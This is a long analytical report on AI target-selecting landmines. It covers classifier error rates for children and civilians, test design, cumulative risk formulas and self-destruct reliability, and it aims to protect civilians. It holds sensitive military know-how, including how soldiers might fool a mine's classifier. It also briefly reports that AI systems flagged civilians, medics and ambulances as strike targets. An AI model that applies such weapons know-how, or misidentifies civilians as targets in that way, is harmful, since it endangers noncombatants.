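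The radar in the 35-person study stood on a table with a clear view of someone walking directly towards it, whereas a mine lies among grass and mud and people cross in front of it at every angle. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *DopNet*, named viewing angle as one of the main difficulties in recognising armed walkers and combined several radars to deal with it, but a single mine has only one viewpoint. *Represent Micro-Doppler Signature in Orders* (2026) described a way to compress radar data on armed and unarmed people behind a wall while keeping the details of their movement. Compression would suit a device with a small battery, but the work concerns indoor activities.

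A classifier can also score well by learning where people are instead of what they are doing. In *Human Activity Recognition using Ceiling-Mounted Multi-Radar Sensors* (2026), a classifier identified the activities of people in a room with 74 per cent accuracy. When the researchers removed the information about each person's position, accuracy fell to 46 per cent. Always guessing the most common activity would have scored 36 per cent. Each activity usually took place in its own part of the room, and the classifier had partly learned those locations. A mine test would have the same flaw if the people playing soldiers always crossed the field and the people playing civilians always kept to the path.

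### Footsteps

The Army Research Laboratory recordings came from four microphones, three seismic sensors, an infrared sensor and an ultrasonic one. With all nine sensors, Dao and colleagues' best methods classified 95 or 96 per cent of passes correctly when trained on one day's recordings and tested on the other's. With one sensor at a time, the methods averaged between 61 and 80 per cent. Some participants carried backpacks or a metal pipe, which made the test more realistic. But everyone followed a known path past the sensors, and the task was only to tell people alone from people with animals. The researchers would have preferred to test whether the methods could tell people from wild animals, but found such recordings too hard to collect.

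*Towards Long Range Detection of Elephants Using Seismic Signals* (2024) describes recording wild elephants with a sensor buried beside an electric fence. It also compares elephant footfalls with human ones and reports a clear difference in their main frequencies. The physical setup is one of the closest to a mine's, since the sensor was buried outdoors and connected to electronics designed for small devices. But an elephant weighs several tonnes, so it is easier to tell from a person than a soldier is from a farmer, when the only difference may be the soldier's pack.

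In *Event Detection and Classification for Long Range Sensing of Elephants* (2025), the researchers could not see every footstep of the wild elephants, so they labelled whole one-minute stretches of the recording in which footfalls were visible on video. Their examples of other events came from different sites, so a classifier could have learned features of the ground as well as of the elephants. Recording soldiers on a training area and civilians in a village would carry the same risk.

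### Children

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs showing 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average the detectors missed 23.8 per cent of the adults and 43.9 per cent of the children. At night the figures rose to 37.7 and 63.2 per cent. The two best detectors missed about 5 per cent of adults and 26 per cent of children. The people in the test were fairly easy to detect, since the researchers included only those who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden.

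*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 of the best methods of the time missed children more often than adults. Children are smaller, appear less often in training pictures, and run, play and bend down more. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal detector for young pedestrians, still reports that the usual datasets lack age labels and that partly hidden children are hard to detect. Tall grass could hide most of a small child from a camera near the ground.

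A car that fails to detect a child always endangers the child, but a mine that fails to detect one does so only if it explodes by default, as Ukraine's example rules suggest. Using the miss rates of pedestrian detectors as false-fire rates in a risk assessment would therefore be a mistake.

Estimating age is harder than detecting a person. Nowak ran his system for 17 days on a working farm in Zimbabwe, with six cameras and one embedded computer. The system confirmed a child in 61 (48 per cent) of the 128 stretches of video that contained a child with a detectable face. The rate for all children would be lower, because this figure excludes those whose faces the system never found. The system did worst with the youngest children. When the age estimator had to judge children under seven from their bodies alone, it defaulted to 22.4 years in 89 per cent of cases, and in those cases a mine that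 spared only recognised children would treat the child as an adult.

The position of the cameras mattered more than the software. The one well-placed camera captured a face for more than a third of the people it tracked, while the other five did so for less than 2 per cent. Nobody can adjust the camera on a scatterable mine, which points whichever way the mine lands. The farm's computer, an Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor, can also draw more than 100 watts, far more than a mine's battery could sustain for weeks. A mine might save power by turning on its camera only when a simpler sensor detected movement, but it would then have less time to get a clear picture.

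### Photographs of military vehicles and people

Military researchers have published some tests of image classifiers on realistic material. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames recorded in France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees hiding some of the targets. The best detector had an average precision of just under 30 per cent. This score is not the same as accuracy, because it falls when a detector misses an object, reports one that isn't there or draws its outline in the wrong place. Some of the lost points came from outlines that left out a tank's gun barrel.

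These detectors did best with people who filled a large part of the picture. That would give a mine an advantage, because someone a few metres away would fill much of its view. The detectors had not been trained on military images, and the researchers conclude that such training is still crucial. But the test put tanks and family cars in one class, "vehicle", and everyone on foot in another, "person", so even a perfect score would not have shown that a detector could tell soldiers from civilians.

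Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested how well a classifier could distinguish types of military vehicle, using 289 images from three public videos filmed in Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third. The researchers link the differences to the quality of the videos. An average of the three results would have hidden how much worse the classifier did on the second video.

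### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a classifier was trained and tested and those in which it is used. Mines are especially vulnerable to this because they stay outdoors for weeks or longer with nobody there to notice when the classifier gets worse. Winter coats hide body heat and make people look bulkier. Snow and frozen ground change how footsteps travel, and dust or mud covers lenses. Developers who collected their training data in summer may not know how the mine will behave in winter.

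Even a camera setting can affect the results. Nowak found that one meant to help with strong backlight also lowered the age estimator's results by 0.8 to 1.8 years. In an earlier comparison, evening light had made the same setting appear to ruin the picture's sharpness. Sensors can also break, as two of the four microphones in the Army Research Laboratory recordings did during part of the work, even though it lasted only two days and researchers were present.

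People's behaviour can change, as the weather does. Civilians near the front may start wearing body armour, and soldiers may switch from vehicles to motorbikes. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that AI can fail on data unlike its training data. Her example is a system that treats all ambulances as targets because fighters once misused one. She is writing about software that recommends targets to human operators. They have a chance to reject a bad recommendation, but no one reviews the target when a mine acts alone.

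Designers can reduce the problem by collecting data in every season and by making the mine stay inert when a sensor fails or the readings are unlike the training data. The second measure protects civilians only when the mine detects the failure or the unfamiliar readings, and a classifier can assign high confidence to a scene it was never trained on.

### Deliberate deception

An error rate measured on ordinary volunteers doesn't show how often the mine will err when people try to fool it, as enemy soldiers will. They may try to pass as civilians, or to set the mines off harmlessly before crossing. Once one unit finds a method that works, others can copy it. A miss rate of 5 per cent in testing could rise to 50 per cent within weeks without any change to the mine.

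If enemy soldiers find ways to defeat the classifier and the army lowers the firing threshold in response, the false-fire rate goes up. A credible test should therefore include a team that tries to defeat it. The army will have good reason to keep the successful methods secret, but it can still tell a legal reviewer how often they worked and how it would change the threshold in response.

### What a credible test would contain

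Testers can replace the explosive with a device that records when the mine would have exploded. Volunteers of all ages can then walk past safely, including the civilians most likely to cause errors: farmers with tools, children of different ages, adults carrying infants, cyclists, people with walking sticks, armed police and men in surplus camouflage jackets. Actors can play wounded and surrendering soldiers. The mines should be tested in the conditions in which people will encounter them, with some half-buried, some muddy, and some with weak batteries or a broken sensor.

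The report should give a false-fire rate for each group of civilians. Viveros Álvarez notes that biased training data could lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants. Suppose half the civilians in a test are men, and the mine explodes against 1.9 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of the other civilians. The overall rate is 1 per cent, but the mine is 19 times as likely to explode against a man as against another civilian. The report should also give rates by posture. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared pedestrian detectors by the position of people's legs and elbows, the direction they faced and which joints were hidden, and a mine test could use similar categories for people kneeling, bending or crawling.

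The classifier should be tested on people and in places that did not appear in its training data. According to *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising human activities on small, low-power devices, measured accuracy falls by ten percentage points on average when no person's data is used for both training and testing. Accuracy also varies from person to person. In *Robust Continuous Human Activity Recognition Using Deep Learning and Distributed Radar Sensors* (2026), accuracy on unfamiliar people averaged 87.6 per cent, but it was 93.1 per cent for one person and 77.5 per cent for another. If the classifier mistakes a farmer for a soldier because of how he walks, it may do so every time he crosses the field.

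The number of trials limits how low a false-fire rate a developer can claim. If the rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough error-free trials to bring that chance under 5 per cent, which takes about 3/*p* trials.

| Claim about the false-fire rate | Error-free trials needed |
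|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the mine makes one error, supporting the 1 per cent claim takes 473 trials instead of 299, and with two errors it takes 628. For a mine with the POM-3's reach, it would take more than 400 error-free trials to support the claim that it harms no more civilians than a PMN when laid in equal numbers. Supporting the rate of 1 in 89,000 from the base-rate example would take about 267,000 error-free trials, which is probably too many for any test with live volunteers.

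These numbers apply to each combination of civilian group and conditions for which the developer makes the claim. Testing ten groups in three kinds of weather would take nearly 9,000 error-free trials for a limit of 1 per cent, and nearly 90,000 for a limit of 0.1 per cent. An army could pay for 9,000 trials, but for 90,000 it would probably have to replay recorded sensor data through the software. That costs less, but it does not test whether a muddy sensor would have recorded the same data.

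The trials also have to be independent, so repeated passes by the same person don't count as separate trials. The radar study of armed walkers had 35 participants, 140 recordings and about 1,000 short samples, but for a claim about people in general, the sample size is closer to 35. Even if the classifier had made no mistakes with those participants, it could still misclassify as many as 8 per cent of people.

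Developers can make an error rate look smaller by quoting it per decision instead of per encounter. A mine that checks its sensors five times a second makes 50 decisions about someone who stays in range for ten seconds. If each decision had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false fire, the person would set off the mine about 40 per cent of the time. But successive errors tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be somewhere between 1 and 40 per cent, and testers can find it only by counting whole encounters.

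An independent laboratory should run the test, not the developer or the unit that wants the mine. It should receive production mines with the software and threshold already fixed, agree in advance on what counts as a failure, and report every trial. Viveros Álvarez points out that advertised success rates can be misleading when a system goes on learning after its test, and that armed forces often keep the details of their systems secret. Even then, a legal reviewer with the right clearance could see the results. The results apply only to the version tested, so the mine should be tested again after any software update or change of threshold.

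## Working out how small error rates add up

A false-fire rate gives the risk for one encounter, but a mine beside a path may have hundreds. A false firing that seems very unlikely on any one day can become likely over a year. Similarly, a flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year has a 26 per cent chance of happening at least once in 30 years.

### From one encounter to many

If a mine has a false-fire rate of *p*, the chance that it stays inert when a civilian passes is 1 − *p*. To harm nobody in *n* encounters it has to stay inert every time, and the chance of that is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers use the same multiplication to find the chance that a machine keeps working when it needs all of its independent parts, as NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, explains. The chance of at least one wrongful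 explosion is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The expected number of wrongful explosions, meaning the average over many identical cases, is *np*.

Both formulas assume that a live mine is present at every encounter and that *p* is the same each time. The first also assumes that encounters are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. The formula for the expected number holds without this assumption, because averages add whether or not the events are related.

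The table uses a false-fire rate of 0.1 per cent and one civilian encounter a day.

| Time live | Encounters | Chance of at least one wrongful explosion | Expected number, if troops replace each exploded mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 | 3.0% | 0.03 |
| 120 days | 120 | 11.3% | 0.12 |
| 1 year | 365 | 30.6% | 0.37 |
| 10 years | 3,650 | 97.4% | 3.65 |

When the risk is low, the last two columns nearly agree, so multiplying *p* by *n* is a good approximation. A theorem in *Modeling the relative risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, which adds up the small risks of an outing, limits the error. If the true chance is no more than 10 per cent, it is at least 95 per cent of the sum. The shortcut fails for long periods, where it can give values above 1, such as 3.65, that cannot be probabilities.

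A single mine can explode only once, so its expected number of explosions after ten years is 0.97, the same as the chance of at least one. The figure of 3.65 is right for a position where troops replace each mine that explodes. Without replacement, *np* is a good estimate of the explosions per mine only over periods short enough that few of the mines explode. Neither formula gives the number of casualties, since one explosion can hit several people.

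Enemy soldiers also set off mines. Suppose that one civilian passes a mine every day and one enemy soldier every ten days, and that the miss rate is 5 per cent. On an average day, the mine has about a 9.5 per cent chance of exploding against a soldier and a 0.1 per cent chance of exploding against a civilian. It will probably explode within two weeks, and the chance that a civilian sets it off is about 1 per cent. If soldiers stop passing, the mine will probably stay active for much longer, and more civilians will pass it.

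### Unequal error rates

Suppose that 100 villages each have one such mine position, which troops restock for a year. If the false-fire rate is 0.1 per cent in every village, there will be 36.5 wrongful explosions on average, and about 31 villages will have at least one. Now suppose that the rate is 1 per cent in ten villages where many people wear surplus army jackets, and zero in the other 90. The average rate and the expected number of explosions are unchanged, but only about ten villages will have an explosion, and those ten will average 3.65 each.

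The chance of at least one explosion in a randomly chosen village has fallen from 31 to 10 per cent, although the total harm is the same. This happens only if the difference in rates persists from one encounter to the next because it comes from the place, the mine or the people. If the rate varies randomly between encounters, with the same average, the chance stays at 31 per cent.

Less extreme differences have smaller effects. *The Wells–Riley Model Revisited II* examines the same problem in airborne infection, where modellers often calculate the risk from an average emission rate instead of averaging the risk over all possible rates. This shortcut overstated the risk by 5 to 27 per cent in some conditions, and made little difference where infection was very unlikely or almost certain.

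An accurate average can hide large differences between people. *Dynamics of trachoma infection in West Africa* estimated the weekly chance of catching an eye infection for 1,410 people, which averaged about 1 per cent but varied ninefold. Over 25 weeks the average risk was 22 per cent, almost exactly the result of applying the average weekly rate to everyone, but individual risks ranged from 8.5 to 42 per cent. Similarly, a single false-fire rate could predict the total number of explosions well but be badly wrong about the risk to farmers.

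### The same farmer every morning

The figure of 31 per cent after a year applies to 365 different people who each pass once. It may not apply to one farmer who passes 365 times, because he walks the same way and carries the same tools each morning. In the extreme case, the classifier makes the same decision about him every time. If it always mistakes one person in 1,000 for a soldier, a randomly chosen farmer has a 0.1 per cent chance of setting off the mine on the first day, and his total risk after a year is still 0.1 per cent. The real figure will lie between 0.1 and 31 per cent, because light, mud and loads change from day to day. The risk therefore depends on the number of different people who pass as well as the number of crossings.

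A farmer who has crossed safely 200 times has good evidence about his own risk but little about his daughter's, and even his own risk may change when he buys a new tool. Some rules would fail for a whole occupation. If Ukraine's planned mine had only the three exemptions that UNIAN reported, the false-fire rate for farmers with steel hoes would be close to 100 per cent, and such a farmer would probably set off the mine on his first crossing. The number of wrongful explosions would then depend on the number of farmers and live mines, and hardly at all on how often each farmer crossed.

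One false fire can also lead to others, increasing the total harm. After an explosion, relatives and medics rush to the wounded person and come within range of the neighbouring mines. They may be running or carrying a stretcher, and testers may not have checked how the mines respond to people moving in these ways.

A fault that is present from the start can affect every later encounter. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks step by step. Half of the errors entered in the first 18 per cent of the run. Something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information or plan. A mine is much simpler, but if its camera lands at a bad angle, it will have a poor view of everyone who passes.

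### One classifier in every mine

An army would probably load the same classifier into every mine of a type. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tests for shared errors in AI forecasts, summarises an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that institutions using one model will make perfectly correlated errors. The mines' errors would be less than perfectly correlated, because view and mud vary from mine to mine, but all the mines would share any blind spot in the classifier.

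Suppose 10,000 civilians encounter mines, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly setting one off. If the errors are independent, the expected number of wrongful explosions is ten, and the actual number will usually be between four and sixteen. Now suppose all 10,000 people are wearing the same new winter coat from an aid agency, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the classifier mistakes this coat for body armour. The expected number is still ten, but there is now a 99.9 per cent chance of no explosions and a 0.1 per cent chance of 10,000, or as many as there are live mines. An army could use such mines for years without an accident and wrongly conclude that their errors are rare and scattered.

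Shared errors also tend to affect the same people repeatedly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Bommasani and colleagues on shared components that cause separate systems to exclude the same individuals. If a civilian walks past ten mines with independent errors, her total risk is about 1 per cent. If the mines fully share a blind spot, the average risk is only 0.1 per cent, but anyone in the blind spot is in danger at all ten mines.

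Buying classifiers from two suppliers may not solve the problem. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, notes that separately trained models often give strikingly similar responses. Judging whether they agree too much requires a baseline for how much independent models would agree, and Jo argues that this baseline is a choice. If two mine classifiers each misclassify 1 per cent of civilians, the simplest baseline multiplies the two rates, so both would misclassify the same civilian in 0.01 per cent of cases. That figure is probably too low, because some civilians, such as hunters in camouflage, are difficult for any classifier.

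Researchers at the US company Vals AI found that leading AI systems flagged civilians, medical staff and ambulances as strike targets, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026). In one comparison, 14 systems received the same AI-generated image. The finding suggests that systems from different developers can make the same kind of mistake, though one image cannot show how often they would wrongly flag the same people.

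### When the error rate drifts

The simple formula also assumes that neither the false-fire rate nor the number of passers-by changes. To drop that assumption, let λ(*t*) be the number of civilian encounters per day at time *t*, and *p*(*t*) the false-fire rate at that time. The chance of at least one wrongful explosion is then

1 − exp(−∫λ(*t*)*p*(*t*) d*t*)

The calculation multiplies the number of civilians who pass each day by that day's false-fire rate, then adds up the results for the whole period. NIST calls this kind of total the cumulative hazard. If the total is *H*, the chance of no wrongful explosion is e to the power of −*H*, where e is about 2.718, and the chance of at least one is 1 minus that figure. The method works because 1 − *p* is almost equal to e to the power of −*p* when the false-fire rate *p* is small, so the chances of no explosion at each encounter can be multiplied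 by adding their exponents. With one encounter a day at a constant 0.1 per cent, the total for a year is 0.365 and the chance of at least one wrongful explosion is again 31 per cent.

This formula allows the error rates to change but still assumes that encounters are independent given those rates. It therefore does not correct for repeated encounters with the same person, such as a farmer who passes every morning.

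*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives two reasons to expect drift: the surroundings change more the longer a conflict lasts, and armies change their uniforms. Suppose the daily false-fire rate rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent over a year. The daily rates then add up to about 1.1, and the chance of at least one wrongful explosion is 67 per cent. Someone who assumed the rate stayed at the 0.1 per cent found in the original test would have expected a 31 per cent chance.

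The number of civilians and the error rate may also rise together. Farmers coming back in spring bring tools and machines that are new to the classifier. Suppose that for half the year there is one encounter every ten days, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and for the other half there are 1.9 a day, with an error rate of 0.5 per cent. The yearly averages are the same as in the last example, one encounter a day and 0.3 per cent, but the chance of at least one error in the year is now 83 per cent. Multiplying the two averages would understate the risk because most people arrive when the error rate is highest.

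### How many mines are still live

Total harm also depends on how many mines can still explode when someone passes by. Three official US figures for mines that outlast their timers differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* put the chance of a mine still being active after a set period at 6 in 1 million. The United States' *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV Mines* (2002) gives the treaty limit for scatterable antipersonnel mines as one functioning mine in 1,000 after 120 days. But 2 to 5 per cent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct, according to an Army manual quoted in *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

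For one million mines, with one civilian encounter per live mine per day and a false-fire rate of 0.1 per cent, the figures give these results:

| Share still live | Mines still live | Wrongful explosions at first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 per million | 6 | One in about 167 days |
| 1 per thousand | 1,000 | 1 a day |
| 2% | 20,000 | 20 a day |

The figures measure slightly different things. A mine that fails to self-destruct may have been broken from the start, or its battery may soon run down, so 20,000 is a pessimistic estimate of the number of live mines, and that number will fall over time.

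It also matters whether mines fail independently. If 2 per cent do, a field of 1,000 will usually contain between 11 and 29 survivors. If the failures come from a bad production batch, most fields will have none and a few may have hundreds. GAO points out that all US mines have used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design since 1970, so they could fail in similar ways.

### A minefield from laying to the farmers' return

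This example uses invented numbers but a typical order of events to show how the number of live mines, the encounters and the error rate combine. An army lays 1,000 target-selecting mines with a false-fire rate of 0.1 per cent. Enemy troops go round the field, so only civilians set off the mines. During 30 days of fighting, a civilian comes within range of each mine once every 100 days on average. The front then moves away, and for 90 days people come back to look at their houses, which raises the rate to one encounter per mine every ten days. After that the farmers return, and each mine has one encounter a day for a year. UN News' *Civilian dangers multiply as drones transform Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026) describes dangers in Ukraine that threaten farming long after the fighting ends.

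| Period | Encounters per live mine | Wrongful explosions if all mines stay live | If 2% stay live after day 30 | If none stays live after day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting, days 1–30 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Front has moved, days 31–120 | 9 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Farmers are back, days 121–485 | 365 | 303 | 6.06 | 0 |
| Total | 374.3 | 312 | 6.54 | 0.3 |

If all the mines stay live, each has 374.3 encounters at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, which gives a total of 0.3743 in the drift formula. The chance that a civilian sets off any particular mine is then 31.2 per cent, or 312 explosions among 1,000 mines. About 97 per cent of these explosions happen after the farmers return. An assessment covering only the fighting would have predicted 0.3 explosions.

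The next table starts from the case in which 2 per cent of the mines stay live, and changes one input at a time.

| Input and starting value | Lower value | Total | Higher value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-fire rate, 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.8 | 1% | 22 |
| Daily encounters once farmers return, 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 10 | 20 |
| Share of mines live after day 30, 2% | 6 per million | 0.3 | 100% | 312 |

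The share of mines still live changes the total most, by a factor of about 1,000. The false-fire rate changes it by a factor of about 30, and the number of encounters by about 17. This ranking depends on the range used for each input. The highest value for the share still live, 100 per cent, applies only to a mine with no time limit. If the mine is known to have a self-destruct mechanism, the plausible range for that share is closer to 6 per million to 2 per cent. The total then varies from 0.3 to 6.5, about as much as it varies with each of the other two inputs.

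Improving the classifier is still worthwhile, and the assumed rate of 0.1 per cent is generous given the published tests on easier tasks. Cutting the false-fire rate tenfold reduces the total from 6.5 to 0.8, but ensuring that no mine is live when the farmers return reduces it more, to about 0.5, even with the original classifier.

### A classifier cannot outlast its battery

All the calculations for a year or more assume that the mine still has power. Many designs would lose power sooner, and this is the main limit on the argument that small errors build up over time. GAO reports that the batteries in US self-destructing mines run down within 90 to 120 days. A mine that ran a camera and a classifier would use more electricity, so it would need a larger battery to last as long.

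If a mine has power for 120 days and encounters one civilian a day, the chance of a wrongful explosion is 11 per cent. The chance stays there once the battery is flat, because the classifier can make no more errors, so the ten-year figure of 97 per cent does not apply. In the minefield example, the batteries would be flat before the farmers came back, and the total would be about 9 instead of 312 even if no mine self-destructed.

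Errors can add up for decades only if the mine has a very long-lived power source, is recharged, or has a trigger that works without the classifier. A mine can run for a long time without a huge battery by keeping its camera off until a simpler sensor detects movement.

A trigger that works without the classifier changes the calculation. Suppose a mine with a reach of 8 metres also has a pressure plate 11 centimetres across that still works when the battery is flat. Someone who crosses the 16-metre strip at a random point has about a 0.7 per cent chance of stepping on the plate. While the classifier was working, the same crossing carried a risk of 0.1 per cent. If the classifier had kept the plate from firing while the battery lasted, the mine would become about seven times as dangerous to civilians once the battery ran out. With one crossing a day, the chance of an explosion within a year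 would then be 92 per cent.

A mine without such a trigger can still injure someone who handles or burns it, but that risk depends on the explosive, not the false-fire rate.

### What a 30-day limit achieves

The 2020 US landmine policy required mines to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement and to self-deactivate as a backup (Human Rights Watch, 2020). If the limit were firm, a passer-by could not set off a mine after day 30. For a single mine that encounters one civilian a day, this would cut the chance of a wrongful explosion to 3 per cent, from 31 per cent over a year or 97 per cent over ten years of continuous power.

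In the minefield example, a firm limit cuts the total from 312 to 0.3, a fall of 99.9 per cent. If the batteries would have died after 120 days anyway, the limit cuts the total from 9 to 0.3, or 97 per cent. If 2 per cent of the mines miss the deadline and keep their power, the total is 6.5, which is still 98 per cent below 312 but more than 20 times the total under a firm limit.

The limit helps less where civilians never leave. Suppose the same 1,000 mines surround an inhabited village and each has one encounter a day from the beginning. There would be about 385 wrongful explosions in 485 days without the limit, and about 30 with it, all in the first month. That is 92 per cent fewer, but 30 wrongful explosions in a month would still be a disaster for a village, and only a better classifier, fewer mines or another site could prevent them.

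The United States argued in its 2002 paper that civilian risk should be measured in mine-years, where one mine-year is one mine staying live for one year, and that the treaty's limits reduce the risk by 99.6 per cent. The paper does not show the calculation. If 90 per cent of mines last 30 days, nearly all the rest last 120 days and one in 1,000 never stops working, the figure implies that a mine without limits stays live for about 35 years. A mechanical mine could last that long, but an ordinary battery could not keep a classifier running for that time.

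Mine-years are a better measure than a count of mines, but they treat every live day as equally dangerous. In the minefield example, the first 30 days account for about 6 per cent of the time the mines could be live but only 0.1 per cent of the wrongful explosions. If civilians were still fleeing through the field in the first week and then stayed away, the early days would be the most dangerous, and a 30-day limit would prevent far fewer wrongful explosions than we would expect from the mine-years alone.

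An army can also undo the benefit by laying more mines. Human Rights Watch's *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004) warns that self-destructing mines could in some ways be more dangerous because armies scatter them in large numbers. In the village example, laying 13 times as many mines would cancel out the reduction. Replacing the field every time it expired would do the same, because 12 successive 30-day fields would expose the village to live mines for almost a year. A limit on the life of each mine therefore needs to go with a date after which no mine in the area may be live.

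## Checking whether mines destroy themselves on time

A 30-day limit protects farmers who return later only if the mines explode or go dead in time. Published failure rates for American mines range from 6 in a million to more than 1 in 10. Some of that gap comes from differences in what people count as a failure. For example, a manufacturer may count a mine as a success if it no longer responds to passers-by, even though a clearance team would treat it as a dud because it still holds its explosive.

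### The timer and the battery

US scatterable mines share a basic design, which GAO describes using an Army field manual. Each mine arms only after receiving two signals at launch, one electronic and the other usually physical, such as the spin of an artillery shell. The electronic signal also sets the self-destruct time. After the mine has had time to settle, its electronics run a self-test. About 0.5 per cent of mines fail the test and blow up immediately. The others stay live until something sets them off or the timer runs out.

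Most systems let users set the mines to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The mines explode when between 80 and 100 per cent of the set time has passed, so those in a 4-hour minefield start to explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes, and those in a 15-day minefield after 12 days. Even if every timer works, people near a 15-day minefield face three days in which mines explode without anyone triggering them.

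The backup is the battery, which should run down within 90 to 120 days. If the battery is flat from the start, the timer cannot run, and the mine lies unexploded where it fell but cannot respond to a passer-by. It is more dangerous if the timer stops while the battery still powers the sensors, because the mine then stays live until the battery runs down.

Relying on the battery to run out as a backup is less predictable in a target-selecting mine. If the mine saves power by keeping its camera off until something moves, its battery lasts longest where few people pass. A mine in an abandoned village could still have power when the villagers return, long after the battery in a mine beside a busy road has run out. Designers could avoid this with a circuit that steadily drains the battery whether or not the camera is on. A reviewer should ask for the maximum time the battery could last, as well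 as the average.

### When the power fails

Amended Protocol II, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), defines self-neutralisation as well as self-destruction and self-deactivation. In self-neutralisation, a built-in mechanism makes the mine inoperable but, as with self-deactivation, leaves the explosive in place.

Whether a flat battery stops the mine from firing depends on the design.

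| Fault | Mine that needs power to fire | Mine that also explodes when its voltage drops | Mine with an additional mechanical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer stops, battery still works | Live until the battery runs down | Explodes as the battery runs down | Live indefinitely |
| Battery fails suddenly | Cannot fire at a passer-by | Cannot fire at a passer-by | Live indefinitely |

Exploding at low voltage gives the mine a second chance to destroy itself, provided the battery fades slowly and the electronics still work. Some mines also have an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when someone tampers with it. The Protocol prohibits a self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device can still work after the mine itself has stopped working.

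After the 1991 Gulf War, an American company called Conventional Munitions Systems cleared part of the battlefield in Kuwait. Its bomb-disposal staff told GAO that they had seen what they thought were dud American mines explode more than a year after the war, with no apparent trigger. They suspected that the desert heat had set them off. These mines need battery power to fire, and their batteries should have been flat for months by then. If the staff identified the mines correctly, a mine that has deactivated on schedule can still kill someone.

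### The limits in Amended Protocol II

Under the Protocol's Technical Annex, no more than 10 per cent of activated scatterable antipersonnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to hand-laid antipersonnel mines outside areas that troops have marked, fenced and monitored.

Out of 1,000 activated mines, the Protocol allows 100 to remain after a month, and one that a passer-by could still set off four months after laying. The other 99 would comply even though each still contained its explosive. Both limits count only "activated" mines, so they exclude mines that never armed.

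The annex requires states to design and construct their mines to meet these limits, but it does not prescribe a test, a sample size or the conditions of use. The test would need as many mines as a test of the same false-fire rate. If 29 mines all self-destructed, the result would support the 10 per cent limit at 95 per cent confidence. Testing the limit of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 mines and 120 days.

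The Protocol sets no numerical limits for anti-vehicle mines. Scatterable ones must have an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup, but only "to the extent feasible". Hand-laid anti-vehicle mines need neither. An army could therefore hand-lay an anti-vehicle mine with an excellent classifier and no timer without breaking these particular rules.

### What 67,000 tests can support

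The US Army's mine programme office told GAO that it had tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and that none was left live after the tests. It put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99 per cent and of self-deactivation at more than 99.999 per cent. The Department of Defense's later figure, from January 2020, of 6 failures in a million covers both mechanisms together. Task & Purpose's *The US military can officially sow the Earth with land mines again* reports that the Pentagon official Victorino Mercado applied this figure to the Gator mines then in stock.

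A run of 67,000 independent trials without a failure gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate under proving-ground conditions is below about 45 in a million. The calculation is the same as for error-free trials of a classifier.

| Claim | Failures per million | Failure-free trials needed | Chance of no failures in 67,000 if the claimed rate is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction works 99.99% of the time | 100 | About 30,000 | 0.1% |
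| Self-deactivation works 99.999% of the time | 10 | About 300,000 | 51% |
| 6 in a million stay active | 6 | About 500,000 | 67% |

The tests support the first claim well for the conditions they covered. If one mine in 10,000 had stayed live, the testers would almost certainly have seen at least one. The record cannot establish the other two claims. A run of 67,000 mines without a failure would be unsurprising if 6 or 10 in a million stayed live, and would still happen about one time in eight if 30 in a million did.

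The Pentagon could reach the figure of 6 in a million without half a million trials by assuming that the two mechanisms fail independently. A mine stays active only if both fail, so it could then multiply the two failure rates. Each mechanism would need to fail no more than about once in 400 trials, and roughly 1,200 trials of each without a failure would be enough to show this. But multiplying the two rates that the programme office gave GAO produces one in a billion, so 6 in a million must have some other basis, which the 2020 statement does not explain.

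The timer and the backup probably do not fail independently. A dead battery stops the timer, but it also disables the sensors, which helps. A fault that stopped the timer and also reduced the current would be harmful, because the battery would last longer in just those mines that had failed to explode. Tests of complete mines provide little information about this, since a mine that blows itself up on day 15 is destroyed before its battery runs down. To test the backup, engineers have to disable the timer in a large sample of mines and wait four months, with some of the mines in the cold.

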